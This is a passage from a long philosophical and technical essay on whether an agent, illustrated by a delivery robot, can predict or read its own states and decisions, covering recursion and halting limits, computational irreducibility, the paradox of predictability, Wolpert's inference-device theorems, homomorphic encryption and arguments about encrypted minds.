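where φ<sub>*e*</sub> stands for whatever *e* computes. In other words, *e* behaves as if someone had already applied *f* to its text. If *f* turns any text *x* into the program "print *x*", the theorem guarantees a program that prints itself. If *f* turns *x* into a program that simulates *x* for at most *T* steps, the theorem guarantees a program that simulates itself for at most *T* steps. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang base a theory of self-improving AI on this second construction, though they find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) applies Kleene's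 theorem to the universe. It proves that we could, mathematically speaking, be living in a simulation on a computer that we ourselves are running.

Kleene's theorem doesn't contradict Breuer's, because a program's text is different from its current state. The text stays the same while the program runs, but the state includes everything in memory and changes at every step. Suppose the robot's program is 10 megabytes and its memory holds 8 gigabytes. The robot could store its program 800 times over, but it couldn't store a record of all 8 gigabytes and still have room to work. In terms of the formula $h(T^n(x))$, it can hold an exact copy of the rules its computer follows, which are part of *T*, but not of the microstate *x*.

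Svozil writes that any system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself, but that having the theory is "no entitlement to omniscience". One reason is the halting problem, which means that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, even from its complete text. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Svozil adds that there is no general method for working out a system's rules from its behaviour, so an agent that doesn't already have its own program may never discover it. The robot doesn't face this problem because its engineers gave it a copy.

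The halting problem doesn't prevent the robot from answering the customer, however, because it concerns questions with no time limit, and the customer's question has one. At a billion steps a second, the program runs about 58 trillion steps between eight o'clock tonight and noon tomorrow. Anyone who knows the starting state and the inputs can find out what the program does in that time by running it for that many steps.

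A deterministic program even has an indirect way to find out its exact state. If it started with a blank memory and has logged every input since, its text and the log determine every bit now in its memory. It can work out any one of those bits by replaying its history. Like the five duplicated bits in the ten-bit agent, the log rules out most of the states the memory could otherwise be in. But the replay takes time, and the program's state has changed by the time it finishes.

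### Learning the answer too late

Suppose the robot simulates its own computer one step at a time, starting at step 0. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation can't reach step *t* before the robot does. Starting later from a more recent state doesn't help, because a simulation that begins at step *s* still needs at least *t* − *s* real steps to reach step *t*. The robot therefore can't learn what it does at noon until noon or later, and the result can affect only its later actions.

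In practice, the simulation would fall further and further behind the robot. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, the robot won't know what it did at step 1,000 until it reaches step 10,000. If it spends all its time simulating itself, it will also learn mainly that it runs simulations. At step 1,000, the simulated robot is simulating step 100 of a second simulated robot, which is simulating step 10 of a third.

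Because of the delay, a deterministic robot can't prove its program wrong by simulating its noon decision and then doing the opposite. By the time it knows what the decision is, it has already made it. So the robot can consistently believe both that its program determines what it does and that it would act differently if it had different information.

But the argument applies only to step-by-step simulation. If a program starts a counter at 0 and adds 1 at every step, you can tell that the counter will read one million after a million steps without running them. A robot that has scheduled itself to shut down at 11:55 can predict that it won't be delivering anything at noon without simulating every step before then. To show that an agent can't predict itself in time, someone would have to show that it has no such shortcuts, or in Wolfram's term, that it is computationally irreducible.

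Making this idea exact is harder than it sounds. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a definition requiring the system's own steps would be too fragile, because a method with slightly different steps would count as a shortcut even if it saved no work. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) propose a more robust definition, first for cellular automata and then for any computable function of whole numbers. A function *f* is irreducible if computing *f*(*n*) requires following approximately the same path as computing *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in turn. They prove that no computation of such a system's *n*th state can be faster than the simulation. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) develops the definition using machines that list a function's values in order, and defines exactly when one such machine approximates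 another.

This theorem would close the gap in the timing argument for any agent known to be irreducible, but it doesn't establish that any particular agent is. Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common, but *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the question of whether the shortcuts don't exist or people simply haven't found them. Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, especially for a program as specialised as a delivery schedule. Even if the robot's complete state were irreducible, there might still be a shortcut to the less detailed answer the customer wants. The coarse-grained automata in the previous section show that a system can have a shortcut for a summary without having one for its details.

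Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, offers a proof that genuine autonomy implies undecidability, meaning that no outside observer has a general method for answering every question about what the agent will eventually do. But Azadi counts an agent as autonomous only if it and its environment can together simulate a universal computer, and undecidability follows almost immediately from that definition. The result also has little bearing on whether individual choices can be predicted. A universal computer programmed to print the number 1 is easy to predict, and an agent's action at noon tomorrow may be easy to predict even if some questions about its unlimited future are undecidable.

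### Telling a system what it is going to do

Suppose the customer now rents a computer a million times faster than the robot's and loads it with a copy of the robot's memory and a good forecast of the robot's surroundings. The simulation reaches the noon decision in less than a tenth of a second. The timing argument doesn't apply, because the fast computer isn't simulating itself. The prediction should be right as long as the customer doesn't tell the robot about it. Telling the robot would give it a message that the simulated robot didn't receive. The customer could include the message in the simulation, but can't know what the message should be until the simulation has finished.

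Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, traces it to papers by Karl Popper, Donald MacKay and Michael Scriven. In 1950 Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics, to make the indeterminism of quantum mechanics seem less novel. MacKay wrote in 1960 about the logic of predicting one's own choices. A forecast of someone's decision may be correct only as long as that person doesn't believe it. In 1965 Scriven imagined an agent that has the same information as its predictor, works out what the predictor will conclude, and then does something else. This led to a debate about which of the two could calculate faster.

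Ismael's version avoids that debate. A box has a green light and a red light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. An engineer could build this box in a deterministic universe, since it only has to turn each of two inputs into one of two outputs. A predictor has complete information about that universe's laws and past, and it must show the box its prediction. Whichever light it predicts, the box will flash the other, even though the laws and the past fix which light will flash and so seem to be enough for a correct prediction. More computing power doesn't help, because the prediction still has to reach the box before the flash.

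Ismael compares this to time travel. A predictor with complete information about the future would be carrying that information back to a device designed to make it false, much as a time traveller might go back to kill his own grandfather. Such stories can be consistent only if something always goes wrong, such as the gun jamming or the traveller slipping on a banana peel. It would be strange if an ordinary deterministic universe needed a series of accidents, arranged from the beginning of time, to keep predictors from contradicting themselves. Ismael concludes that the puzzle assumes a perfect predictor inside the universe, which determinism doesn't provide.

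Under determinism, the total state of the universe at one time fixes its state at later times. A predictor inside the universe can collect facts about the past indefinitely, but no list of facts includes the information that nothing else exists. In Newtonian physics, for any list of past events, there is a possible universe in which all of them happen and the predicted event doesn't, because another object interferes. In relativity, signals can't travel faster than light, so at eight o'clock tonight the robot can't have any information about a particle that is then 17 billion kilometres away. If the particle is approaching at almost the speed of light, it could hit the robot's memory just before noon tomorrow.

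Ismael also concludes from relativity that events too far away to have affected us yet have no objective place in time relative to our here and now, so we are wrong to think of them as already settled and on their way. On this view, the total state of the universe is information "from the future", and the future is open in a stronger sense than our not knowing it. Someone who thinks all of space-time simply exists will probably not accept that conclusion, but the point about prediction requires only that the agent can't get the information.

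The missing information seems to be the less important half of the solution in practice. Even in a shielded room, where distant particles would hardly ever affect it, the box would still defeat every prediction it received. Ismael explains this with what she calls interference. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, and every route from the facts about the past to the flash goes through it. The predictor therefore can't work out what will flash without first working out what it will predict. It then has to revise the prediction, which changes the flash, and so on.

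The difficulty disappears if the predictor doesn't have to tell the box its real prediction. It can tell the box "green", write "red" on a piece of paper in another room, and be right. So it's possible to know what the box will do, but not to tell the box the correct prediction.

Unlike the box, most systems can be told truthfully what they will do. Suppose the robot must either deliver or recharge, and the customer tells it which it will do. The robot could respond in four ways. If it delivers whatever it hears, "you will deliver" is true. If it recharges whatever it hears, "you will recharge" is true. If it always does what it is told it will do, whichever announcement the customer makes will be true. Only if it always does the opposite can the customer make no true announcement. In general, if *r* is the function that turns an announcement into an action, a truthful announcement is a fixed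 point, an *m* for which *r*(*m*) = *m*.

A public prediction about a quantity can be correct even when people react against it. Suppose a traffic service announces that a share *p* of drivers will use a bridge. The announcement puts some drivers off, so the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the service announces 80 per cent, only 32 per cent use the bridge. If it solves *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p* and announces the fixed point, 50 per cent, it will be right. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, accordingly rejects an older claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of someone learning it. Engineers routinely make such allowances when they design adaptive control systems.

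How much interference matters depends on what is being predicted. According to Ismael, people can ignore it almost entirely when predicting the tides in New Zealand, but it is very disruptive in social life, where election forecasts influence who votes and investors act on one another's predictions. An agent predicting itself is an extreme case, because the forecast is part of the system that is about to act.

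Interference can also be useful. A computer can't give a false answer to the question "What answer are you about to display?", so it can display whichever answer has the best effects. Ismael thinks decisions work in much the same way. An agent that asks itself what it will decide can't get the answer wrong, because whatever it settles on is its decision. Ismael also uses this idea to explain the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between the prediction "I'm going to be sick" and the intention "I'm going to go for a walk", which helps to make itself true.

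So an agent can treat its decision as a free choice, then predict the rest of the future assuming it has made that choice. How confident it should be depends on how well its decisions control what it does. People can be almost certain of raising a hand one second after deciding to, but less certain of exercising all month. The robot could make its noon decision tonight instead of trying to predict it, and tell the customer how often it keeps to its plans. This works only if the robot is willing to decide tonight, and it might prefer to wait until it knows how full the battery is.

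Ismael uses the same analysis to criticise the physicist Seth Lloyd, who explains our sense of freedom by computational limits. Lloyd argues that, because of the halting problem, a decision-maker has no general way to tell whether it will reach a decision, and that it can't in general find out what it will decide with less work than deciding. Ismael replies that computational limits are irrelevant, because even an agent that could quickly simulate its decision could take the result into account and do something else.

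This reply is a good account of why people feel free, but it is too quick as an account of self-prediction. The robot isn't trying to prove anyone wrong, and if it could get an accurate forecast tonight of its noon decision, it might well go along with it. But the forecast would arrive too late, which is much closer to Lloyd's explanation than to Ismael's.

### A question that every device gets wrong

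In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves related limits without assuming that anything is built to be contrary. The proofs assume very little about what it takes to predict, observe or remember something. Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe, and *u* one such history. An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's configuration in history *u*, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history.

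Now let Γ be any feature of the universe that has at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if it has a setup that guarantees the right answer to each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, for every value γ there must be a setup *x* such that

$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) \quad \text{for every history } u,$$

where δ<sub>γ</sub>(Γ(*u*)) is 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ and −1 if it isn't. Wolpert's smallest example has only three possible histories. Dressed up as a weather forecast, it looks like this:

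| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | clear |
| *b* | 2 | no | clear |
| *c* | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 occurs in histories *a* and *c*, and in both the device correctly answers "Will it be clear?" Setup 2 occurs only in history *b*, where "no" is the correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" So this device infers the weather. Its success under setup 2 shows little, since the sky is clear in the only history where that setup occurs. But the definition is deliberately lenient, so that a device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

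For every device, there is some feature of the universe that it can't infer. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, *Y*. One of the questions it then has to answer is "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" The correct answer is 1 when *Y* = −1 and −1 when *Y* = 1, so a setup that guaranteed the correct answer would require

$$Y(u) = -Y(u),$$

which is impossible, because *Y*(*u*) is never zero. Adding a second device to handle the questions that defeat the first doesn't help. The two of them together, with some rule for choosing between their answers, make up another device, and the same proof applies to it.

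Ismael imagines a computer that is supposed to hold all factual knowledge, and asks it whether the answer about to appear on its screen will be "no". The computer can't answer truthfully, although any other computer could, and so could this one at any other time. The question is about an ordinary physical event with ordinary effects. If the computer's designers ruled it out as a trick, and a camera were pointed at the screen, they would also have to rule out the questions of what the camera will record and what anyone who watches the recording will say about it.

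Wolpert also gives a version with a question about the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, classical universe displays its answer at eight o'clock tonight. Let *G* be the set of all possible states of the universe at eight in which the display reads "yes". The laws of physics carry these states forward to a set *H* of possible states at noon tomorrow. We ask the computer whether the universe will be outside *H* at noon. If it answers "yes", the universe is in *G* at eight and will be in *H* at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe is outside *G* at eight. Classical laws never carry two different states to the same state, so the universe will also be outside *H* at noon, and the answer is wrong again. The computer would fail even if its programmers had loaded the correct answer into its memory, because either answer is wrong once the computer displays it.

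One could reasonably object that no customer would ever ask about *H*. Wolpert accepts that the limits often don't matter in practice, and shows that for any single feature of the universe, some possible device can infer it. The robot's noon decision would be one of the unanswerable questions only if it depended on the robot's answer in the wrong way, as it does when the robot always does the opposite of what it announces. "Will you deliver?" is then a question of Wolpert's unanswerable kind, and the robot plays the role of the red and green box in its own prediction. The theorem doesn't prevent a robot from answering if its decision is unaffected by what it announces.

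A second theorem concerns devices that predict each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If they could, the first would have a setup that guarantees *Y*<sub>1</sub> = *Y*<sub>2</sub>, which answers the question "Is the other one's answer 'yes'?" The second would have a setup that guarantees *Y*<sub>2</sub> = −*Y*<sub>1</sub>, which answers the question "Is the other one's answer 'no'?" Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. In that history *Y*<sub>1</sub> = *Y*<sub>2</sub> = −*Y*<sub>1</sub>, which is impossible.

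One device may still infer the other. The building's central computer might be able to predict everything the robot will announce, but if the two are distinguishable, the robot can't also predict everything the central computer will announce. If engineers divide the robot's own software into a forecaster and a planner that they can configure independently, at most one can infer the other's conclusions. Wolpert also considers a stronger relation, in which one device can work out what another would conclude under every possible setup, as a universal computer can run any program. No device has that relation to itself, and no two devices have it to each other, even if they aren't distinguishable.

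Both theorems need few assumptions. They don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and they hold in a universe with a finite number of states. They assume no limit on computing power, so they apply even to a device that could solve the halting problem. They also don't depend on the order of events. A device that answers after the event must still get at least one question wrong, so the theorems limit memory and observation as well as prediction.

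These results depend on requiring that the answer be guaranteed correct. A device counts as inferring something only if it has setups that give the right answer in every possible history where they occur, so it fails if they give a wrong answer in even one history out of a trillion.

### Partial, approximate and undisclosed predictions

Bounded agents can rarely offer guarantees of that kind about anything, and they get by without them. Breuer's theorem rules out a record that distinguishes every state, though an agent seldom needs one. The ten-bit agent can't record its complete state in four bits, but it can choose how to sort its states into 16 groups. If it only needs to know how full its battery is, four bits will record the charge to the nearest sixteenth or so.

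An agent can also settle for being right most of the time. The robot's log of past noons gives the correct decision nineteen times in twenty, and none of these theorems rules out that accuracy. They imply only that accuracy can fall sharply on particular questions. A device that must say whether its own answer will be "no" is wrong every time, and a robot that reliably defies its own announcements can't improve its record by studying itself more carefully. Wolpert's probabilistic result for pairs of devices limits the product of their chances of error, and resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in form. But most questions about an agent aren't connected to its answers in this way, so its average accuracy can still be high.

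Finally, the robot could keep a prediction from the part of itself that the prediction is about. Its forecaster might send the customer an estimate tonight and store a copy where the planner can't read it until the afternoon. The planner would then decide as if no forecast existed, so it couldn't deliberately defy the forecast or go along with it. The separation would never be perfect, since the forecaster uses the same battery, and a long enough calculation could send the robot to the charger. The customer could plan around the forecast, but the robot couldn't use it to decide whether to top up overnight.

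## Can an agent work out its thoughts and choices from a low-level model of itself?

The robot can't simulate itself exactly in time, but a summary of its circuits might be enough, just as a summary of the air in a tyre is enough to predict the pressure. This would work only if a reliable rule gave later summaries from earlier ones, so that the robot could skip most of the steps in $T^n$. The robot would also need a way to compute *h*, the function from physical states to the corresponding beliefs and decisions, with the resources it has.

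### From voltages to bits to decisions

Going from voltages to bits causes no trouble. Because logic gates cancel small disturbances, this summary meets the coarse-graining condition almost perfectly.

Going from bits to decisions has no comparable protection against small errors. Suppose the robot's program scores delivering and recharging, then picks the option with the higher score. At noon the scores are 611 and 608, so the robot should deliver. In binary, 608 is 1001100000. If the third digit from the right flips to 1, the score for recharging becomes 612 and the robot goes to the charger. Changing one of the 64 billion bits in the robot's memory has changed its decision, whereas changing the speed of one in every 64 billion air molecules in a tyre would not change the reading on any pressure gauge.

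Averaging makes the tyre's pressure predictable because each molecule contributes only a little to it. Averaging helps less with the robot's memory, where most bits have no effect on the noon decision and a few can settle it on their own. Feedback helps more. Once the robot has chosen the charger, it steers around obstacles until it gets there, so its destination is easier to predict than its path. Many decisions are also lopsided. If the scores were 900 and 200, the same flipped digit would make no difference. A coarse self-model should therefore predict lopsided decisions well and close ones badly, but the robot is most likely to need forecasts for the close ones.

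### Finding a belief in memory

Reading a present belief from the hardware is a different task from predicting a future decision, and it can be very easy. Suppose the robot has a memory map, which lists the address and format of every quantity the program stores. To find out how much charge it believes its battery has, the robot looks up the address, measures 32 voltages, reads each as a 0 or a 1, and converts the result to a percentage, such as 62 per cent.

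Without the map, the robot has only two billion unlabelled 32-bit numbers, or 8 gigabytes of data. To find the number that records its battery charge, it could repeatedly run the battery down a little and see which numbers fall. If half of the unrelated numbers also fell by chance each time, 31 trials would reduce two billion candidates to about one. This is laborious but possible. It would be harder in a real computer, because programs move data around, keep copies in different formats, and calculate some quantities only when needed.

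More complicated beliefs are also harder to spot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs, one simple (linear) and one highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before its output, the simple answer accounted for over half of the variation in activity and the complicated one for only about 5 per cent. Someone looking for the strongest signals would find the simple answer and could easily miss the complicated one, even though the network used both in the same way.

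Changing a signal and observing the behaviour can confirm that the signal matters, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers can do this only with signals they have already found. They also note that neuroscientists' methods have given unexpected results on computing systems that people already understood. An agent that studied itself starting from its hardware might therefore get an accurate but lopsided picture of its own beliefs.

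### Computing on encrypted data

All these searches rely on some visible relation between the contents of memory and the world. Encryption can hide that relation. With ordinary encryption, someone has to decrypt data before computing with it, but fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that is still encrypted. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that one party encrypts its data and sends it to another, who computes on it and returns an encrypted result. Only the first party can decrypt the result, and the second learns nothing about the data or any intermediate value.

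A toy version shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit, take a random multiple of 101, add a small even number, and then add the bit. To decrypt, divide by 101 and look at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. For example:

- 37 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 3,744, which encrypts a 1.
- 52 × 101 + 4 + 0 = 5,256, which encrypts a 0.

Someone who doesn't know the key can still add these two numbers to get 9,000. Dividing 9,000 by 101 leaves a remainder of 11, which is odd and so stands for 1, the sum of 1 and 0. Multiplying the two original numbers gives 19,678,464. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 28, which is even and so stands for 0, the product of 1 and 0. Addition and multiplication of bits (counting 1 + 1 as 0) are enough to build any logic circuit, so in principle a computer could run any program this way without the key.

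The toy version isn't secure, and after a few multiplications the remainders grow too large to decrypt correctly. The cryptographer Craig Gentry devised the first scheme that supports both operations without such limits. Lampinen and colleagues say such schemes are still too slow for many practical uses.

### An argument from encrypted minds

In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with a thought experiment in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of a human brain, and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in the computer's galaxy, it seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. The question is whether the simulated brain is conscious.

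In 2025 Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, turned this into an argument about reductionism. She is mainly concerned with beliefs rather than what experiences feel like, so the delivery robot can serve as an example. Suppose that the robot and its building are both part of a computer simulation, so that everything stays encrypted.

Her argument starts from supervenience, the claim that the physical state of the universe fixes which beliefs exist in it. The function *h* therefore exists, whether or not anyone can compute it. She also assumes that a digital computer running the right program can have a mind, and that secure homomorphic encryption is possible. Nobody has proved that such encryption is secure, but cryptographers generally believe that some versions would resist even quantum computers.

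Taylor argues that the robot would still have its beliefs if someone encrypted the simulation and left the key next to the computer. Anyone could use the key to decrypt the results, which would be the same as without encryption. If a company encrypted its simulated workers and later decrypted a report they had written, it would be odd to claim that nobody had thought about the report.

Next, someone moves the key one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. It would be strange if any single centimetre made the difference between the robot having beliefs and having none. Finally, someone destroys the key. If this ended the robot's beliefs, they would depend on a distant event that had no effect on the computer. So the robot still believes that its battery is 62 per cent full. The physical state fixes this belief, but nobody can efficiently work out the belief from that state.

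"Efficiently" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible key isn't efficient, because the time doubles with each extra bit. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, possible values, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Aaronson notes that the best known quantum methods for this sort of problem typically reduce the number of steps only to its square root. That would be 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or about ten trillion years at the same speed. Real schemes have different kinds of keys, and a codebreaker would look for a faster method than trying them all, so the argument assumes that no much faster method exists. The robot already has its belief and can use it to plan the afternoon without searching for anything.

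Aaronson describes a similar case from the quantum computing theorist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public encryption key, but not the decryption key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has it read the emails. If the uploaded Alice is conscious, she reads them in plain text, but extracting what she has learned would take exponential time. From outside, only an ordinary computation has happened. Gottesman comments that decrypting a message and learning what it says are normally the same thing, but not in this case.

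These cases are usually about outside observers, but they apply to self-models too. Suppose someone gives the encrypted robot a complete and accurate list of the physical states of the computer that runs it, written as numbers like 3,744. The robot believes that its battery is 62 per cent full, and the states on the list determine that it believes this, but the robot can't find the belief in the list unless it knows the key. An agent can therefore have a belief without being able to derive it from a description of its own parts.

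### Does physics leave something out?

Taylor concludes that mind exceeds physics "epistemically", meaning that some mind knows something that no one could efficiently determine from the physical facts. She then asks whether someone who knew everything about reality, including anything that physics omits, could determine it efficiently. She considers three answers:

- **Mind exceeds reality.** Even complete knowledge of reality wouldn't be enough to work out the belief efficiently. The robot's experiences would then be like mathematical facts that are hard to compute, and only "potentially real".
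- **Reality computes more than physics does.** Our universe might run on something more powerful than a quantum computer. Inhabitants of the Game of Life could protect their messages with a code that our quantum computers could break, and something outside our universe might be able to break our codes in the same way.
- **Reality contains more information than physics does.** Facts about beliefs might be part of reality in their own right, alongside the microscopic facts. Reductionism would then be false, strictly speaking, because describing only the microscopic level would discard information that an efficient reasoner couldn't recover.

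She says she doesn't know what to think, but finds the first answer the least intuitive and expects one of the others to be true. In the discussion of her post, she added that reductionism "works" for reasoners with unlimited computing power but not for bounded ones, who sometimes can't recover even a high-level fact that an agent directly observes, such as its own belief.

One of her readers objected that we can't infer what exists from how hard something is to compute. A person looking at a rainbow knows how it looks, and it may be intractable to calculate this from the atmosphere and the light, but nobody concludes that rainbows are something beyond physics. Taylor replied that the calculation isn't obviously intractable. If it is, she thinks the rainbow raises the same problem as encryption, which just makes the problem easier to notice. She also thinks that hard computations have to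 happen somewhere. When someone produces a new bitcoin, for example, we assume that a computer did the enormous amount of calculation required.

But the encrypted robot doesn't seem to need any hidden work to explain its belief. Planning an afternoon is easy, and the computer did it in encrypted form. Decrypting the result would be hard, but nobody has done that and the robot doesn't need it. The first answer, which she calls Path A, therefore seems less strange than its name suggests. Another reader, J Bostock, called it the most intuitive of the three, and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make it possible to compute the brain's contents efficiently.

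The rainbow's defender also argued that her reasoning would prove too much, because biological structure, turbulence and the economy are all hard to compute from microscopic facts. Her answer separates the difficulty of reading a system's present large-scale state from the difficulty of predicting its future one, as the formula $h(T^n(x))$ also does. With turbulence, it's easy to read the present large-scale flow from the positions and velocities of the molecules, and only the future flow is hard to predict. Interpreting a cell-by-cell scan of a small animal would take a lot of work, but there is no sign that it would be as hard as breaking a code. Encryption makes even the present state unreadable. Her answer seems right, and it implies that most natural systems don't support her argument.

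Bostock also suggested that an outsider might still be able to find the mind. Encryption is a reversible map from one set of states to another, so an observer who can build a causal model of an ordinary brain might be able to build the same model of the encrypted one. Taylor answered that if the encryption is secure, finding the right abstractions would be intractable. Another participant explained that observers make sense of a brain partly by seeing what goes in and comes out, and by noticing when it returns to a similar state. Under encryption, the surroundings look as random as the brain does, and the same state looks different each time. Even in the toy version, someone without the key couldn't tell from the numbers 5,256 and 917 that both encrypt a 0.

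*Celene's thoughts on consciousness* suggests that finding a mind under encryption isn't very different from finding one in ordinary hardware, which is already far from any natural description of a mind. The two tasks may be similar in kind, but they require very different amounts of work. The unencrypted robot could find its battery estimate in about 31 trials.

### Whether anyone is in there

The encrypted computer might also not have a mind at all. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that running the right program can't produce consciousness because symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process. Taylor's argument assumes that it can, at least if the argument is about consciousness.

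The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different doubt in the comments on Aaronson's post. She proposed that the universe is running a program only if its physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs, as judged by an agent with a particular model of the world. An agent without the key can't predict how the computer's states would differ if the encrypted Alice behaved differently, so Kosoy concludes that Alice should expect to experience nothing inside the encryption. But someone might find the key later, decrypt the results and discover a sensible delivery route. It's hard to see how that could happen unless something had planned the route.

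Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, rely on the fact that one encrypted text can have two meanings. In their toy version, 3,744 decrypts to 1 with the key 101 and to 0 with the key 103. They show that, in a simple scheme, an encrypted input can be constructed that decrypts to a video of a question with one key and a video of a cat with another. The computer goes through the same steps either way. If its experience depends only on those steps, it can't match both what a person would experience on hearing the question and what they would experience on seeing the cat. Wegloop and Vach conclude that it's impossible to simulate a particular conscious experience.

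They consider the reply that the computer produces both experiences at once, but reject it because people could then interpret ordinary physical processes as producing huge numbers of experiences. *Abandoning functionalism* discusses a rule that would prevent many of these interpretations. Under this rule, calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve the problem on its own. The rule excludes "translating" a waterfall into a chess game, because the translator has to work out the chess moves. But dividing by 101 doesn't involve planning a route, so the rule would count the encrypted computer as having planned one. With two keys and a specially constructed input, the computer may really be carrying out two people's computations at once.

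Adele Lopez proposed leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that has sensors and can reason about what they detect. Taylor replied that she was mostly talking about beliefs anyway. The version without consciousness is probably the best form of the argument for self-prediction, because a robot's battery estimate can guide its behaviour whether or not the robot is conscious.

So the conclusion about knowledge is much better supported than the conclusion about what is real. If secure encryption is possible and an encrypted program can have beliefs, no efficient method can read every agent's beliefs from its physical state. The conclusion that physics is incomplete also requires the assumption that whatever is real must be efficiently computable from reality, and the replies give good reasons to doubt this. The encrypted robot can still regard the description of its parts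 as true and complete, even though it can't read its beliefs from that description.

Even the conclusion about knowledge concerns an extreme case. Taylor shows that no efficient method works for all agents, but the ordinary robot has one that works for itself, the memory map. A robot that drives real wheels can't keep everything encrypted, because the motors need readable commands. If it carries the key to decrypt them, the key is part of its physical state. Someone with a complete record of its memory could then try each stretch of 256 bits as the key, which would take about 64 billion attempts instead of 10<sup>77</sup>. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that because encrypted computation is slow, brains and neural networks may be under practical pressure to represent things in simpler ways. Most agents are therefore probably easier to read than the encrypted robot, though perhaps harder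 than a robot with a map.

### Using several models at once

The robot could use the map to read what it believes tonight, but not what it will decide tomorrow. In their discussion of world models at MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that agents need models at several levels of detail, which they compare to having several Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities). Because its processing power is limited, the agent has to use the less accurate networks most of the time and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. It also has to translate between the networks, because the levels don't line up perfectly.

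Here is a case in which a rough model does better than an exact one. It's eight in the evening, the battery is at 70 per cent, and the charger is out of use until morning. The robot's night rounds use about 2 percentage points of charge an hour. The actual figure varies independently from hour to hour, with a standard deviation of half a point. After 16 hours the expected charge is

$$70 - 16\times 2 = 38 \text{ per cent},$$

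with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2$ points. The chance that it will be below 40 per cent is therefore about 84 per cent. The robot's log shows that it recharges below 40 per cent and delivers otherwise, with one exception in twenty. If the exceptions are equally common on both sides of the threshold, the chance that it will recharge is

$$0.84\times0.95 + 0.16\times0.05 \approx 0.81.$$

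A pocket calculator could do this almost instantly. If the robot tells the customer it will recharge, it will be right on about 81 out of 100 such nights.

By noon, the transistor-level simulation has only reached 58 seconds past eight, when the battery was at 69.97 per cent, because it runs a thousand times slower than the robot. If the robot assumes that nothing important will change after that, it will predict a delivery and be wrong about four times in five. If it decides that the simulation gives it no information about noon and tosses a coin, it will be right half the time. The rough model gives a better forecast even though every result from the simulation is correct.

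Even with a simulation that ran at half its own speed, the robot would learn by noon only how full its battery had been at four in the morning. It could have read that from the gauge at the time.

An intermediate model might do better than both. The robot has its own code. Suppose the routine that makes the noon decision takes a thousandth of a second to run. The robot can use the rough model to generate a thousand plausible sets of conditions for noon, with the charge usually between 34 and 42 per cent, and run the routine on all of them in one second. It guesses the results of the 16 hours of computation in between instead of simulating them, but it gets the decision from the real code.

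Suppose tomorrow's parcels are marked urgent. The program takes urgency into account, but the 40 per cent rule doesn't because the log contains very few urgent days. The routine chooses delivery in 900 of the thousand runs, while the log-based rule still gives an 81 per cent chance of recharging. Demski and Garrabrant note that a conflict like this may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or it may mean that one model needs serious revision.

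The robot can check by running the routine on the conditions recorded at past noons. If the results match what it actually did, the code is probably right and the rule has left out urgency. If they don't match, the robot may be running a different version of the program from the one it has stored, or its hardware may be faulty. In either case, the more detailed model needs correcting, despite its extra detail.

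Demski and Garrabrant don't give a rule for when to switch levels, but a simple one would be to switch when the expected improvement is worth more than the computation costs, provided the answer arrives in time. If a wrong answer costs the customer 20 euros, and the robot expects the routine to raise its chance of being right from 80 to 90 per cent, running the routine is worth 2 euros. Running the transistor-level simulation is worth nothing, because it can't simulate events up to noon before noon arrives. However, the robot has to estimate the improvement before running the computation, and its estimate may be wrong.

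Values are another reason to keep the high-level models. Demski and Garrabrant think everything people value probably exists only in such models, so people can keep their values when their understanding of the low level changes. Similarly, a robot that discovered an error in its theory of transistors could go on trying to deliver parcels.

### A smaller self and a self on demand

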